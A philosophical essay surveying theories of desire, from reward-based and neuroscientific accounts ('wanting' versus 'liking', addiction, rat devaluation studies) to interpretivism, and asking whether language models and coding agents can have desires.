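One of Pober's examples is Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host, and she loves them. From then on she orders them whenever she can. Her brain treated the frog legs as a reward from the first bite, so the original theory seems to imply that she had wanted them all along. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that she had always wanted a certain taste, perhaps that of chicken, and didn't know frog legs had it. Pober grants that this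 is possible, but he thinks it is more natural to say that Marge had no desire for frog legs before the party and acquired one there.

The opposite happens to Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it is much too sweet for him. Since it brings him no reward, the original theory implies he didn't really want it. Pober says he wanted it very much, and most people would probably agree.

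Pober's main argument is based on timing, not on these intuitions. Desires are supposed to move us to get things, so they have to be active before we get them. The brain can't register a reward as received until it arrives, but it can expect the reward beforehand. In an experiment by Schultz and colleagues in 1992, monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first their dopamine cells responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light and no longer to the juice, which by then was no surprise. On Pober's theory, a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds in this way to signs that juice is coming.

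Arpaly and Schroeder might answer that past rewards teach the brain what to expect, and that these expectations then move us to act. The state that registers reward would then still cause action, but less directly. But Pober thinks an occurrent desire is a standing desire that has become active. On that view, if expectations move us when we act on a desire, the standing desire must be a state of the part of the system that forms expectations.

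Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected this option because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content. For example, you can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. They differ in what you should do if they don't match the world. If you wake up to clouds, you should give up the belief, but if you owned a machine that controlled the weather, you could keep the desire and change the sky. So in Pober's view, a desire could involve a prediction, as long as we don't use it as we use a belief.

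This seems a fair reply to the objection, but Pober's theory faces a difficulty that the original avoids. On this theory, a wholly unexpected pleasure can't satisfy a desire you already had, because there was no expectation for it to satisfy. That is the right result for Marge, but it seems less clearly right for a baby tasting milk for the first time.

The choice between the two theories affects how much we should blame people for what they do because of addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder compare someone who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with someone who does the same to watch a football match. Most of us would condemn both but think somewhat worse of the football fan. Yet Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we should judge people by their intrinsic desires, and the addict seems to want cocaine very badly.

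Their solution, as Pober explains it, is that the addict's desire is weaker than it looks. Addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, and the reward system comes to predict far more reward than the drug delivers. Suppose a dose is worth 0.3 but the system keeps predicting 0.9. Ordinary learning would lower the prediction, but in addiction it stays too high. On the original theory, the desire corresponds to the 0.3. The rest of the addict's motivation comes from the faulty prediction, and we shouldn't hold it against the person. On Pober's theory, the prediction is the desire, so the desire corresponds to the full 0.9 and this excuse fails.

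Pober thinks there may well be other excuses for addicts. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* suggests one, that the addict's desire may be so strong that it overwhelms an ordinary amount of self-control. The reviewer also doubts that an addict's cravings are out of proportion to the desire, since a craving may simply be what a strong unsatisfied desire feels like. (Berridge, whose data Pober reinterprets here, denies that this part of the brain computes expected reward at all.)

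### The radio man and two imaginary species

Quinn's man who turns on every radio he comes across was a problem for the action theory, which seems to imply that he wants to turn them on. The reward theory avoids that result because it holds that a disposition to act isn't enough for a desire. If finding a radio on doesn't produce a reward signal in his brain, he doesn't want it to be on.

But suppose it does produce one, and everything else about him stays the same, so he still gets no pleasure from the radios and sees no point in turning them on. Pober mentions this version in a footnote and leaves it for another paper. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that this man does desire to turn on radios. I suspect most people who shared Quinn's intuition about the original man would have the same intuition about this one, since they weren't thinking about his dopamine.

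The signal that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice suggests a possible mechanism for the original man's behavior. He might turn on radios simply because he always has.

Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, invented two species to test Schroeder's theory more directly. The Unconditionable are born able to do everything that we have to learn through rewards, and they can't learn that way themselves. Otherwise they are much like us. They have a state that leads them to do whatever they believe will bring about a certain result, and they are happy when they succeed and frustrated when they fail. Schroeder's theory still implies that they have no desires, because they can't learn through rewards.

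The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours, but all they do is twitch. When a twitch happens to come before something their brains treat as a reward, they become more likely to twitch that way again. They never do anything because they believe it will get them what they want. On Schroeder's theory, the Creatures of Habit have desires and the Unconditionable don't. Sinhababu thinks the reverse is true.

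Schroeder could reply that people once had intuitions about water too. If XYZ isn't water despite resembling it, then perhaps what moves the Unconditionable isn't desire despite resembling it. But one of Sinhababu's readers compared the case to an imaginary species just like us except that it never commits the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that black is due after a run of red. It would be absurd to conclude that this species has no beliefs, even if the fallacy were part of our best theory of human belief. Denying desires to the Unconditionable seems similar, though reward learning is a much bigger part of our lives than the gambler's fallacy.

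Even if Sinhababu is right about both species, desire might still be a natural kind, though one without a hidden essence. But the cases affect which inferences it would support. If the Unconditionable have desires, you can't infer that a creature will learn from getting something just because it wants it. According to the review of *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sinhababu drew heavily on Schroeder's work in this later book without accepting Schroeder's whole view.

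### A language model with fixed weights

The reward theory requires neither feelings nor a body, so it could apply to some simple machines. Tan considers a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its actor pushes the cart forward or backward, and its critic predicts how much reward each push will bring. After each push, the program subtracts the predicted reward from the actual one and uses the error to improve its predictions, as in Juan's case. Tan concludes that such programs can represent things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires.

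Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory. The program does have something important in common with animals, because computer scientists based such algorithms on psychologists' models of animal learning. But we can't expect every finding about animals to hold for it. The mice that waited ten minutes between rewards learned about ten times as much from each one, whereas a program with a fixed learning rate would learn the same amount however long it waited.

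A language model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, change during training, but developers usually keep them fixed while people use the model. An agent fixing a bug may try one repair after another until the software works, and none of this changes its weights.

On the action theory, fixed weights don't matter. If the agent is disposed to do whatever it believes will get the software working, it wants the software to work. One can doubt whether it has beliefs, or whether the disposition is broad enough, but the same doubts would apply if its weights were changing. Reinforcement learning may explain how the agent acquired the disposition, as childhood explains many of ours.

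On the reward theory, the agent seems to lack the desire, because success produces no signal that changes its later dispositions. It resembles the Unconditionable, who also act without learning from reward. Anyone who thinks the Unconditionable have desires should not treat fixed weights as proof that a model has none. However, the Unconditionable also have feelings like ours. If that is why they seem to have desires, we can learn less about language models from the comparison.

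A defender of machine desire might compare the model to a sleeping person, who isn't learning from rewards either but still has standing desires. But a sleeper's reward system is intact and will work again in the morning. For the model to learn from reward again, developers would have to restart its training and supply a way of scoring its attempts. If they reversed the scores, the same model would learn to break software. This suggests that what counts as a reward depends on the training setup and not on the model.

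The same point makes it doubtful that a language model meets Schroeder's condition even during training. His theory requires the learner's own representation of P to help produce the learning signal. When a separate program runs the model's code and awards a point if it works, the model needn't represent success. The condition is more plausibly met when the model grades its own attempts, because its own representations then contribute to the signal. On Pober's theory, one would also look for something that predicts the reward. Some training methods use a critic for this, but developers don't normally run it once the model is in use, so any remaining expectation of reward would have to be inside the model itself.

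Models can also learn within a conversation. If one repair fails and another works, the agent will often try the successful kind first the next time, although its weights haven't changed. The reward theory doesn't require learning to be stored in any particular place, so this could count as reward learning. Suppose the fixed weights cause the model, whenever it represents the software as working, to strengthen whatever tendency led to that result for the rest of the conversation. Then the model would have a standing desire for working software, even though what it learned would be lost when the conversation ended. On the action theory, the same learning would usually change only the model's beliefs about how to get what it wants.

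A model that repeats a successful repair may just have learned a fact about the software. You go to a different shop when you hear that the nearest one has closed, and this isn't reward learning. To tell reward learning from learning a fact, we could let a repair succeed many times and then give the model convincing evidence that the repair no longer works. If the model had only learned a fact, it should stop using the repair at once. If success had strengthened the tendency itself, the model should go on favoring the repair for a while, as people do with old habits.

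## Wanting, liking and valuing as separate states

Psychologists have used a similar test on rats since the early 1980s, except that they make the reward unappealing without changing what the rat knows about the action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and used a drug to make the rats ill after eating one of the two foods, until the rats refused to eat it. When the lever came back it delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that it led to a food they now disliked. Rats that had been put off the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had been put off the free food.

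To do this, a rat has to combine what it knows about the lever with how it now values the pellets. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it passes this "devaluation" test, which is a stricter requirement than persistence despite obstacles. Adams later found that rats passed the test if they had earned 100 pellets before falling ill, but not if they had earned 500. The rats with more training had formed a habit and went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good, although they refused to eat the pellets.

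Longer practice doesn't always have this effect. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can stay goal-directed after long training. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five experiments in which more practice failed to create habits in people. But habits and goal-directed actions seem to depend on different parts of the striatum. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found that damage to one part made rats act out of habit when they would normally have been goal-directed, and that damage to another part had the opposite effect.

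On its own, this is evidence that animals don't always act on a desire, not that there are several kinds of desire. A rat that presses out of habit resembles Quinn's man with the radios. Even the action theory can deny that the rat wants the pellets, since the rat won't eat them when they are in front of it.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Until the late 1980s, Berridge and most of his colleagues believed that being drawn to a reward and enjoying it were aspects of a single state, and that dopamine produced the enjoyment. Roy Wise had observed that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, much as undrugged animals do when the food stops coming. He inferred that the drugs had taken away the pleasure of eating.

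But an animal might stop working for food that it still enjoys. Berridge's group needed a sign of pleasure that took no effort, so they looked at the faces animals make when they taste something. A baby licks its lips at a sweet taste, and gapes and shakes its head at a bitter one. Rats do much the same, and they went on licking their lips at sugar when researchers blocked their dopamine. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2013) describes a more drastic experiment, in which researchers destroyed 98% of the dopamine neurons in the rats' striatum. These rats ignored freely available food and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube, but they reacted normally when something sweet was put in their mouths.

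Berridge calls what these rats had lost "wanting", in quotation marks, or incentive salience. It is the pull that a reward, or a cue for one, has on an animal. The cue grabs the animal's attention, and the animal approaches it and works for the reward. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction, whether or not the animal consciously feels it. "Wanting" can also increase by itself. Electrodes that activated the dopamine system made rats eat eagerly without increasing their "liking". Unlike dopamine, opioids doubled or tripled "liking" reactions when researchers injected them into certain spots in the brain about a cubic millimeter in size.

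Lip-licking may not show pleasure, since rats still do it after surgeons have cut the brainstem off from the rest of the brain, and few people would say that such a rat enjoys its sugar. In intact rats, though, the reactions don't depend only on taste. A rat that gapes at very salty water will lick its lips at it when its body is short of salt. In humans, too, drugs that block dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not their ratings of how much they like it. Berridge argues that people often misdescribe their feelings, so he can't put too much weight on these ratings. Still, the ratings and the rats' facial reactions are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

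Cindy Wyvell's experiments count against the idea that dopamine makes an animal expect more pleasure, even if it doesn't increase the pleasure itself. On some days her rats pressed a lever to get sugar, and on others they heard a sound that signaled free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into some rats' brains and an inactive substance into the others'. During the test, no sugar came. While it was quiet, both groups pressed equally often, so the amphetamine didn't seem to have raised their expectations. When the sound came on, both groups pressed more, but the rats on amphetamine pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than the other rats did during the sound. These surges faded within about a minute of the sound stopping, though dopamine levels stayed high. If dopamine had made the rats expect more pleasure from sugar, the effect would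 probably have lasted after the sound stopped.

### Values that need tasting

Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were full, without delivering any food. They pressed less only if they had eaten that food before while full. Similarly, rats he had trained while full pressed more when hungry only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. It seems that a rat learns how good a food is when hungry or full only by eating it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

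"Wanting" can change without any such lesson. In an experiment Berridge describes, rats learned that whenever a metal lever came through the wall, they would get a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They hated it, and shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them lose sodium overnight, a condition laboratory rats never normally experience. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it as if it signaled sugar water. They hadn't yet tasted the salt in their new condition, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it.

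An animal seems able to value a food in at least two ways. Its goal-directed actions depend on what it has learned from eating the food, while how strongly a cue for the food attracts it can depend on what its body needs at that moment. The same split may occur within a person. People who are short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving salt, but they can crave it intensely once they come across something salty.

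But "wanting" in these rats still depended on what they had learned. They must have kept some record that the lever meant salt, because if they had remembered only that it meant something horrible, they would have kept away from it. The result also matters to the dispute over what dopamine signals. Holton and Berridge think the famous studies linking dopamine to prediction errors may have been misleading, because researchers varied what the animals had learned but kept their bodily state the same. "Wanting" and learned value would then have risen and fallen together, and nobody could have told which one dopamine tracked.

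### Addiction

According to Holton and Berridge, addicts can want a drug intensely without enjoying it, expecting to enjoy it, or seeing anything good in it. Their explanation is that repeated heavy drug use makes the dopamine system in susceptible people overreact to drugs and drug cues, and that this change can last for years after they stop. "Wanting" can therefore grow while "liking" declines. Berridge also mentions a study in which addicts worked for cocaine infusions, and chose them over salt water, when the dose was too small to feel.

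There are several rival explanations:

- Addicts take drugs to avoid withdrawal. But many relapse long after withdrawal is over, and cocaine is very addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are mild.
- Addiction is a habit. But habits usually take over when our attention is elsewhere, whereas thinking about the drug is what puts an addict most at risk.
- Addicts mistakenly expect the drug to be very pleasant. This would make their desire for it a means to pleasure, but some addicts say they expect none, and Wyvell's rats pressed harder without any sign of higher expectations.

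Carruthers adds another argument against the habit explanation in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he set aside because it overlapped with Holton and Berridge's chapter. An addict who can't inject a drug will just as readily snort it, and may make elaborate plans to get hold of it. A habit is a disposition to do a particular thing, but this addict will do whatever gets the drug. On the action theory, the addict therefore desires the drug, even if the state is otherwise unlike an ordinary desire.

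Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, provide similar evidence in people who weren't already addicted to anything. At least 15% of the patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling, shopping or pursuing a hobby to excess. The patients don't seem to get more pleasure from these activities than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

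Addicts can still have some control over their drug use. Most get over their addictions by their mid-thirties, often with little help, and addicted pilots who face random drug tests are very good at quitting. Many addicts also enjoy their drugs, especially at first. But if even some of them strongly "want" what they neither like nor value, "wanting" isn't a reliable guide to what a person enjoys or thinks worth having.

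### Philosophers' divisions

Some philosophers had divided desire before most of these experiments. In 1986, Wayne Davis argued that the word "desire" has two senses. You might want to go to the dentist because you have good reason to, even though the prospect doesn't appeal to you. Davis calls this volitive desire. You have an appetitive desire when something appeals to you, like a second slice of cake. Volitive desires better predict what people will do, and appetitive desires what they will enjoy. Only volitive desires rest on reasons. Davis thought that the two usually influence action together, because finding something appealing gives you a reason to pursue it.

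Davis's senses of desire don't match the states that Berridge separates. They leave out "wanting", the state that the experiments provide the best evidence for. When an addict "wants" a drug but no longer enjoys it, the "wanting" isn't volitive, because it doesn't respond to the addict's reasons. It isn't a typical appetitive desire either, because it is a poor guide to pleasure.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, similarly distinguishes wanting something in a behavioral sense, which is just being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The addict's case suggests why this matters. Even if your life goes well when you get what you want, it's not obvious that it goes better each time you get a drug that you want only in the behavioral sense and take no pleasure in.

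In *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?*, Tamar Schapiro complains more generally that philosophers use "desire" in two ways without noticing. Sometimes it is a placeholder for whatever led someone to act, so that anything you do on purpose is something you wanted to do. At other times it means something more specific that comes over you, like a craving, which you may or may not go along with. Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to see it in a favorable light. Schapiro considers this fairly uncontroversial if it is about the placeholder, but then it is a theory of how to explain actions. If it is about states like cravings, she says, it doesn't address the main puzzle of how we can be passive in the face of our own motivation.

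If Schapiro is right, some theories of desire don't compete, because they are about different things. The action theory fits the placeholder sense of "desire" quite well, while Berridge's work is about something more like cravings. A finding that "wanting" needs dopamine would do little to explain why someone keeps a promise.

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses incentive learning to separate desires from basic drives. Rats need to learn what a food is worth to them when they are hungry, but they don't have to learn to be hungry. Butlin concludes that hunger is a drive that shapes our desires and isn't a desire itself. Matthen disagrees in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*. He thinks hunger feels just like a desire to eat and is a basic desire, one we don't derive from wanting something else.

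Several findings reported by Berridge suggest that a bodily need does little to motivate animals by itself. Rats don't eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue that they associate with eating while hungry can make them eat even when they are full. In some studies, rats didn't learn to press a lever that sent food straight to their stomachs unless they also tasted something sweet. This supports Butlin if hunger is just the body's need for food. But Matthen says that hunger is a desire to *eat*, and the rats whose food went straight to their stomachs didn't get to eat anything. Dogs that received all their calories through a vein kept eating normal meals and became obese, which also suggests that animals want to eat and not just to have enough nutrients. Butlin and Matthen may disagree partly about whether "hunger" refers to the bodily need or the desire to eat.

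### The argument for splitting desire

These experiments support an argument like those that Griffiths and Machery made about emotion and concepts:

1. "Wanting", "liking" and valuing something as a goal depend on partly different systems in the brain.
2. Drugs, disease or damage can change one of them without changing the others in the same way.
3. So what we learn about one of them may not hold for the others.
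4. What we ordinarily call desire involves all three.
5. So "desire" doesn't name a natural kind, and psychologists should study the three separately.

The argument needs to distinguish more carefully between desire and its signs. Holton and Berridge point out that it is unsurprising that wanting and liking are different states, because we usually want things before we get them and enjoy them afterward. If pleasure is just a common effect of desire, as Schroeder believes, desire can still be one kind of thing when the pleasure is missing. The division between "wanting" and considered desire is harder to reconcile with desire being one kind. Both lead people to pursue things, so either could be desire itself, and in an addict they conflict.

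The step from 2 to 3 is also a problem. A stroke can leave someone unable to see movement but still able to see color, and we don't conclude that vision is an arbitrary grouping. Parts that damage can separate may still work together as one system. In Boyd's terms, whether they form a natural kind depends on whether something in healthy animals keeps them together.

There is good evidence that something keeps "wanting" and "liking" aligned. Hunger makes food taste better and makes cues for it more attractive, and thirst does the same for water. The rats that ran to the salt lever "wanted" the salt, contrary to all their past experience, at a time when they would have liked it. The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from past "liking", but it also suggests that the body's needs adjust "wanting" and current "liking" together.

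### Liking as an early estimate

Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, offers a reason why animals would have both "liking" and "wanting". A food's long-run value to an animal depends on how nourishing it is, but the gut takes time to measure this. By then the animal has done many other things, so it's hard to tell which action led to the nourishment. The tongue can give a quick estimate, because in nature sweet things are usually nourishing. Dayan suggests that this estimate is "liking", and that the later signal from the gut, which reaches the dopamine system, determines how much the animal comes to "want" the food.

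His model adds one term to the usual prediction error:

Prediction error = reward now + (new estimate − old estimate) + (new expectation − old expectation)

The expectation is the future reward that the animal has learned to predict, and the estimate is the quick guess from taste. If a rat tastes a very sweet food with no nutritional value, the estimate goes from 0 to 2, which adds 2 to the prediction error, and the rat immediately starts learning that the food is worth seeking. But no signal of nutrients arrives from the gut, so the estimate falls back to 0, which subtracts 2 from the error. Over a whole meal the two changes cancel, so a wrong estimate can speed up or delay learning but can't change what the animal finally learns.

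Dayan simulated three foods. The first, sweet but not nourishing, became attractive very quickly and then lost all its value. The second, nourishing but not sweet, gained value slowly and ended up with the most. The third, moderately sweet and as nourishing as the second, reached the right value fast and stayed there. These results are predictions, since Dayan knew of no one who had tried this on animals. They fit much earlier research in which animals tasted one thing while a tube put another into their stomachs, and what reached the stomach mattered more in the long run.

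If Dayan is right, "liking" and "wanting" are separate for a good reason, and they should usually agree. They should diverge when a taste is misleading, as with artificial sweeteners, or when a drug acts directly on the dopamine system. But his model mainly covers food. It unites the two by function, since both help the animal assess the same thing, but their mechanisms still differ. Dayan also admits that it isn't clear how the "wanting" value affects planning, although it should. The model therefore leaves out the conflict between "wanting" and considered goals, which causes the most trouble for a unified account of desire.

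### Valence as a single kind

Carruthers thinks the natural kind here is valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. In *Liking versus Wanting* he argues that valence is probably the same in fear, pain, depression, enjoyment and a longing for a drink, and that it comes from one network in the brain. In *On Valence* he describes it as the currency people and animals use to make intuitive decisions. Someone choosing between a concert and an early night can imagine each and compare how good they seem, though they have little else in common.

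Carruthers applies this to desire in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book. He objects to many philosophers' definition of pleasure as an experience that you want to have or to continue, because you can take pleasure in finishing a tedious job without wanting the finishing to go on or wanting another such job. He thinks pleasure explains desire instead, since to desire something is to represent it in a way that includes pleasure. Desires also include an urge to act, which you follow unless you stop yourself, but valence is what enters directly into decisions. He treats goals and intentions as distinct from desires.

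This makes desire a fairly unified state but excludes much of what we call wanting. On this view, the joyless addict has a goal but no desire for the drug. In his earlier draft, Carruthers explained such cases by proposing two routes to a goal. You can imagine the options and go for the one that seems best, or a part of the reward system can give you a goal without making it seem good. Either way, you then plan and act as usual. This is a plausible account of the addict, and it also explains why it can be so hard to tell from outside which route produced the goal.

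Valence may be less unified than Carruthers thinks. He counts the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure. Dayan groups the same signals with "wanting" and contrasts them with the pleasure of taste. An experiment that separates taste from nutrition may therefore count as splitting pleasure itself on Carruthers's view, but as splitting pleasure from "wanting" on Dayan's. Anyone who says that valence is one kind needs a way to choose between these readings that doesn't just follow from their theory.

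### Whether motives explain behavior

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, make a different objection to general terms like "desire". Psychologists often explain behavior by a broad motive such as a "need for competence", which is supposed to explain why monkeys play with puzzles and why students keep studying. But saying that people explore because they need to feel competent doesn't explain how the exploring comes about. Murayama and Jach call this the black-box problem.

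Murayama and Jach describe a mechanism that could produce the behavior attributed to a need for competence. A learner notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the answer. Finding the answer is rewarding, so the learner becomes more likely to look again, and the more it knows, the more gaps it notices. Such a learner will explore for years as though it wanted to master its environment, even though no part of it represents mastery. Murayama and Jach conclude that the need for competence is a pattern people see in the behavior and doesn't cause it.

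In *Motivational constructs*, one of 25 published commentaries, Scarantino (2025) replies that finding a mechanism for a motive doesn't stop the motive from being a cause. Making people thirstier makes them drink more, however thirst works in the brain. Otherwise the computations that Murayama and Jach prefer wouldn't be causes either, since they too depend on physical processes. He adds that Murayama and Jach admit motives support useful predictions, which is a reason to count motives as natural kinds. But he agrees that the need for competence is a flawed construct, because it lumps together a student choosing a major and a rat exploring a maze, and the processes behind these are probably very different.

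In their response, Murayama and Jach accept that broad motives allow useful generalizations, but compare them to the average person, who is useful in explanations but doesn't exist. They doubt that experiments can show that such motives are causes. If teachers learn to give students more freedom and the students then work harder, the training had an effect, but it may have changed many things besides a "need for autonomy". This objection is fair for vague motives but much weaker for hunger or thirst, and Murayama and Jach themselves say that their criticism applies less to basic motives. Other commentators thought that researchers had long been studying the processes behind motives. For example, *Definitional devils and detail* (2025) argues that the critique overlooks the progress researchers have made.

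Calling desire a natural kind can suggest that the term supports good predictions, or that it names a single part of the mechanism. The exchange helps separate these two ideas, because the curious learner shows that the first can be true without the second. You could predict quite well what the learner will do by saying that it wants to understand things, but you would be wrong to expect one state inside it that you could switch off to make it stop.

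### Where "desire" predicts well

For mammals, the evidence favors several states with their own mechanisms, which ordinarily work together as one system. This counts against the idea that a single brain state produces all the marks of desire. But it doesn't make desire a mere collection like jade, because in a healthy animal "wanting", "liking" and learned value inform one another, and the same bodily needs affect them all.

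That is why the ordinary word "wants" works well most of the time. If your dog is begging for chicken, you can expect it to come when you hold the chicken up, to enjoy eating it, and to be back in the kitchen tomorrow. You can also expect it to lose interest for a while after a big meal. You don't need to know about dopamine to predict any of this, and replacing "wants" with three technical terms would only make it harder to say.

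The predictions become less reliable when something affects only one part of the system. Berridge reports that many people with schizophrenia who show little interest in pleasant things still rate ice cream as highly as anyone else while they are eating it. Doctors used to take that lack of interest as a sign that they couldn't feel pleasure. If their problem is with "wanting", a more enjoyable activity may not help much, since they already enjoy things once they are doing them, and helping them get started might do more good.

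## Desire as a cluster of dispositions or a matter of interpretation

You can predict what a begging dog will do without knowing about dopamine, and some philosophers think this is because dopamine is no part of what desire is. On their view, to want chicken is to do, feel and notice enough of the things typical of wanting chicken. Neuroscientists can find out how a dog's brain produces this pattern, but on this view they won't find a hidden essence of desire, as chemists did with water, because desire doesn't have one.

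Holistic theories treat desire as a cluster of dispositions or a matter of interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds some commonplaces to the usual features of desire, such as that creatures tend to want what they need to survive, though nobody says exactly how many of the listed features are enough. One advantage of these theories is that they don't tie a desire's strength to any single effect, so they can allow that a sleepy parent still cares as much as ever.

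### Roles, patterns and clusters

For functionalists such as David Lewis, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the right causal role. Nora's desire for tea is whatever state in her leads her to the kettle, makes the thought of tea pleasant and keeps bringing it to mind. Desire could then be a natural kind if the same sort of state plays this role in every creature that wants things. But the experiments on "wanting" and "liking" suggest that in mammals several states share the role, and a computer might fill that role differently. Desire would then be a category like "predator", whose members do the same thing but may do it in very different ways.

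Functionalists have some trouble with a creature that shows only half the marks of desire, because they need a single state that produces most of them. For example, an addict may be in a state that drives them to pursue a drug and captures their attention, even though they no longer enjoy the drug or see anything good in it. Functionalists can say that this state is a desire that plays its role imperfectly or that it is something else. There may be no right answer, because it is vague how much of the role a state must play to count as a desire.

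Interpretivists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett think a desire belongs to the whole creature, so they don't look for an inner state. For them, to have a desire is to behave in ways best explained by supposing that you have it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a definition along these lines from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to do things that would probably achieve it if their beliefs were true.

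A single action is therefore not enough to identify a desire. If Nora walks to the station kiosk, she may want tea and believe the kiosk sells it, or she may want a newspaper and believe the kiosk sells newspapers. An interpreter has to watch what else she does and assume that she is fairly consistent in choosing means to her ends. If she turns back whenever she reads that the kiosk has no tea, she probably came for tea rather than a newspaper.

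This can make desires sound as though they exist only in the interpreter's mind. Dennett replied that they are "real patterns". In his sense, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more efficiently than by listing every detail. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, mention the "glider" from the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on or off at each step. A glider is a group of five lit squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Recording a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares over 400 steps takes 400 million entries. But if you know where the glider starts and which way it is heading, you can work out that it will travel 100 squares along the diagonal. Similarly, "She wants tea" is far shorter than a description of Nora's brain, and it still predicts that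 she'll boil water in a saucepan if the kettle breaks.

Desire could be a natural kind on this view too, since real patterns support inference, but most of the inferences would be about behavior. An interpretivist can say that Murayama and Jach's curious learner really wants mastery, while a functionalist would first look for a state that plays the role of desire. When a creature has only some of the marks of desire, an interpretivist asks whether ascribing the desire still predicts its behavior better than the alternatives. Ascribing the desire does predict better for the addict, but not for the rat that presses a lever out of habit and then refuses the pellets.

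In *What desires are, and are not*, Goldman (2017) prefers a cluster analysis, with criteria such as motivation, feeling and attention. Together the criteria are sufficient for a paradigm case of desire, but no single criterion is necessary or sufficient. On this view, the addict has an atypical desire, or something close to one. Goldman argues that this account explains more than Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory does. He also thinks a mature psychology could keep the concept of desire even if nobody reduced it to something in the brain.

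A cluster in Goldman's sense needn't be one in Boyd's. Goldman's criteria are for deciding what counts as a desire, whereas Boyd also requires mechanisms that keep the properties together. Healthy mammals seem to meet both conditions. But developers could build a machine that met several of Goldman's criteria for unrelated reasons. It might then have desires, but you couldn't infer that it met one criterion from the fact that it met another.

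### From Othello to coding agents

All three views make it easier for a machine to have desires than the reward theory does, since none of them requires learning from reward. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a 2026 paper by Henry Shevlin, mentions an experiment in which language models played roles in an imaginary village. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses one of these agents, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent was disposed to do what would tend to make the party a success, given what it had observed. If a desire is just such a disposition, the agent wanted the party to go well.

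Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and then whether the models have robust dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first question. Their evidence includes a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that internal states like these meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, such as carrying information about the world and affecting what the system does.

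They consider three objections to this part of their argument:

- A model that receives only text can't represent the world outside the text. But it may form hypotheses about what lies behind the text, and many models now take in images as well.
- Developers train models merely to predict the next word. But representing the world is a good way to predict words, for instance in a physics textbook.
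- Models just memorize. But a network that was learning a kind of arithmetic first memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones, then found a general method and did well on both.

These replies support the claim that models have something like beliefs more strongly than the claim that they have desires, because a system could represent an outcome in detail without caring whether it happens. The Othello network represents the board, but it learned to continue games with legal moves, and nothing in the result suggests that it was trying to win.

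So the second question matters more for desire. One worry is that a chatbot can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing could still want things. They also cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously decided whether to accept one. This is weak evidence of a desire, since earlier text can change a model's output for many reasons, and ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change. Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, which is close to what Stalnaker's definition requires.

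But these agents get their goals from their users, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein discuss start each session with no memory of the last. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt, so an agent's apparent goals may not form a coherent whole.

Getting a goal from someone else seems the least serious of these problems, because people adopt their employers' goals all the time. But an agent may be disposed to do as it is told without being disposed to get the software working, just as an employee may finish a report only to keep the job. You could test for this by withdrawing the instruction halfway through. An agent that wanted working software for its own sake should show some tendency to carry on. Memory doesn't seem essential either, since a person with severe amnesia can want lunch. The patchwork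 is harder to dismiss, because an interpreter needs some consistency.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but that whether they have desires is an open question. They expect the question to be easier to settle under theories that require inner representations with the right role, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model. Under interpretivism, the question depends on behavior, and there is much less behavioral evidence about models than about people.

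### Quasi-desires and cheap desires

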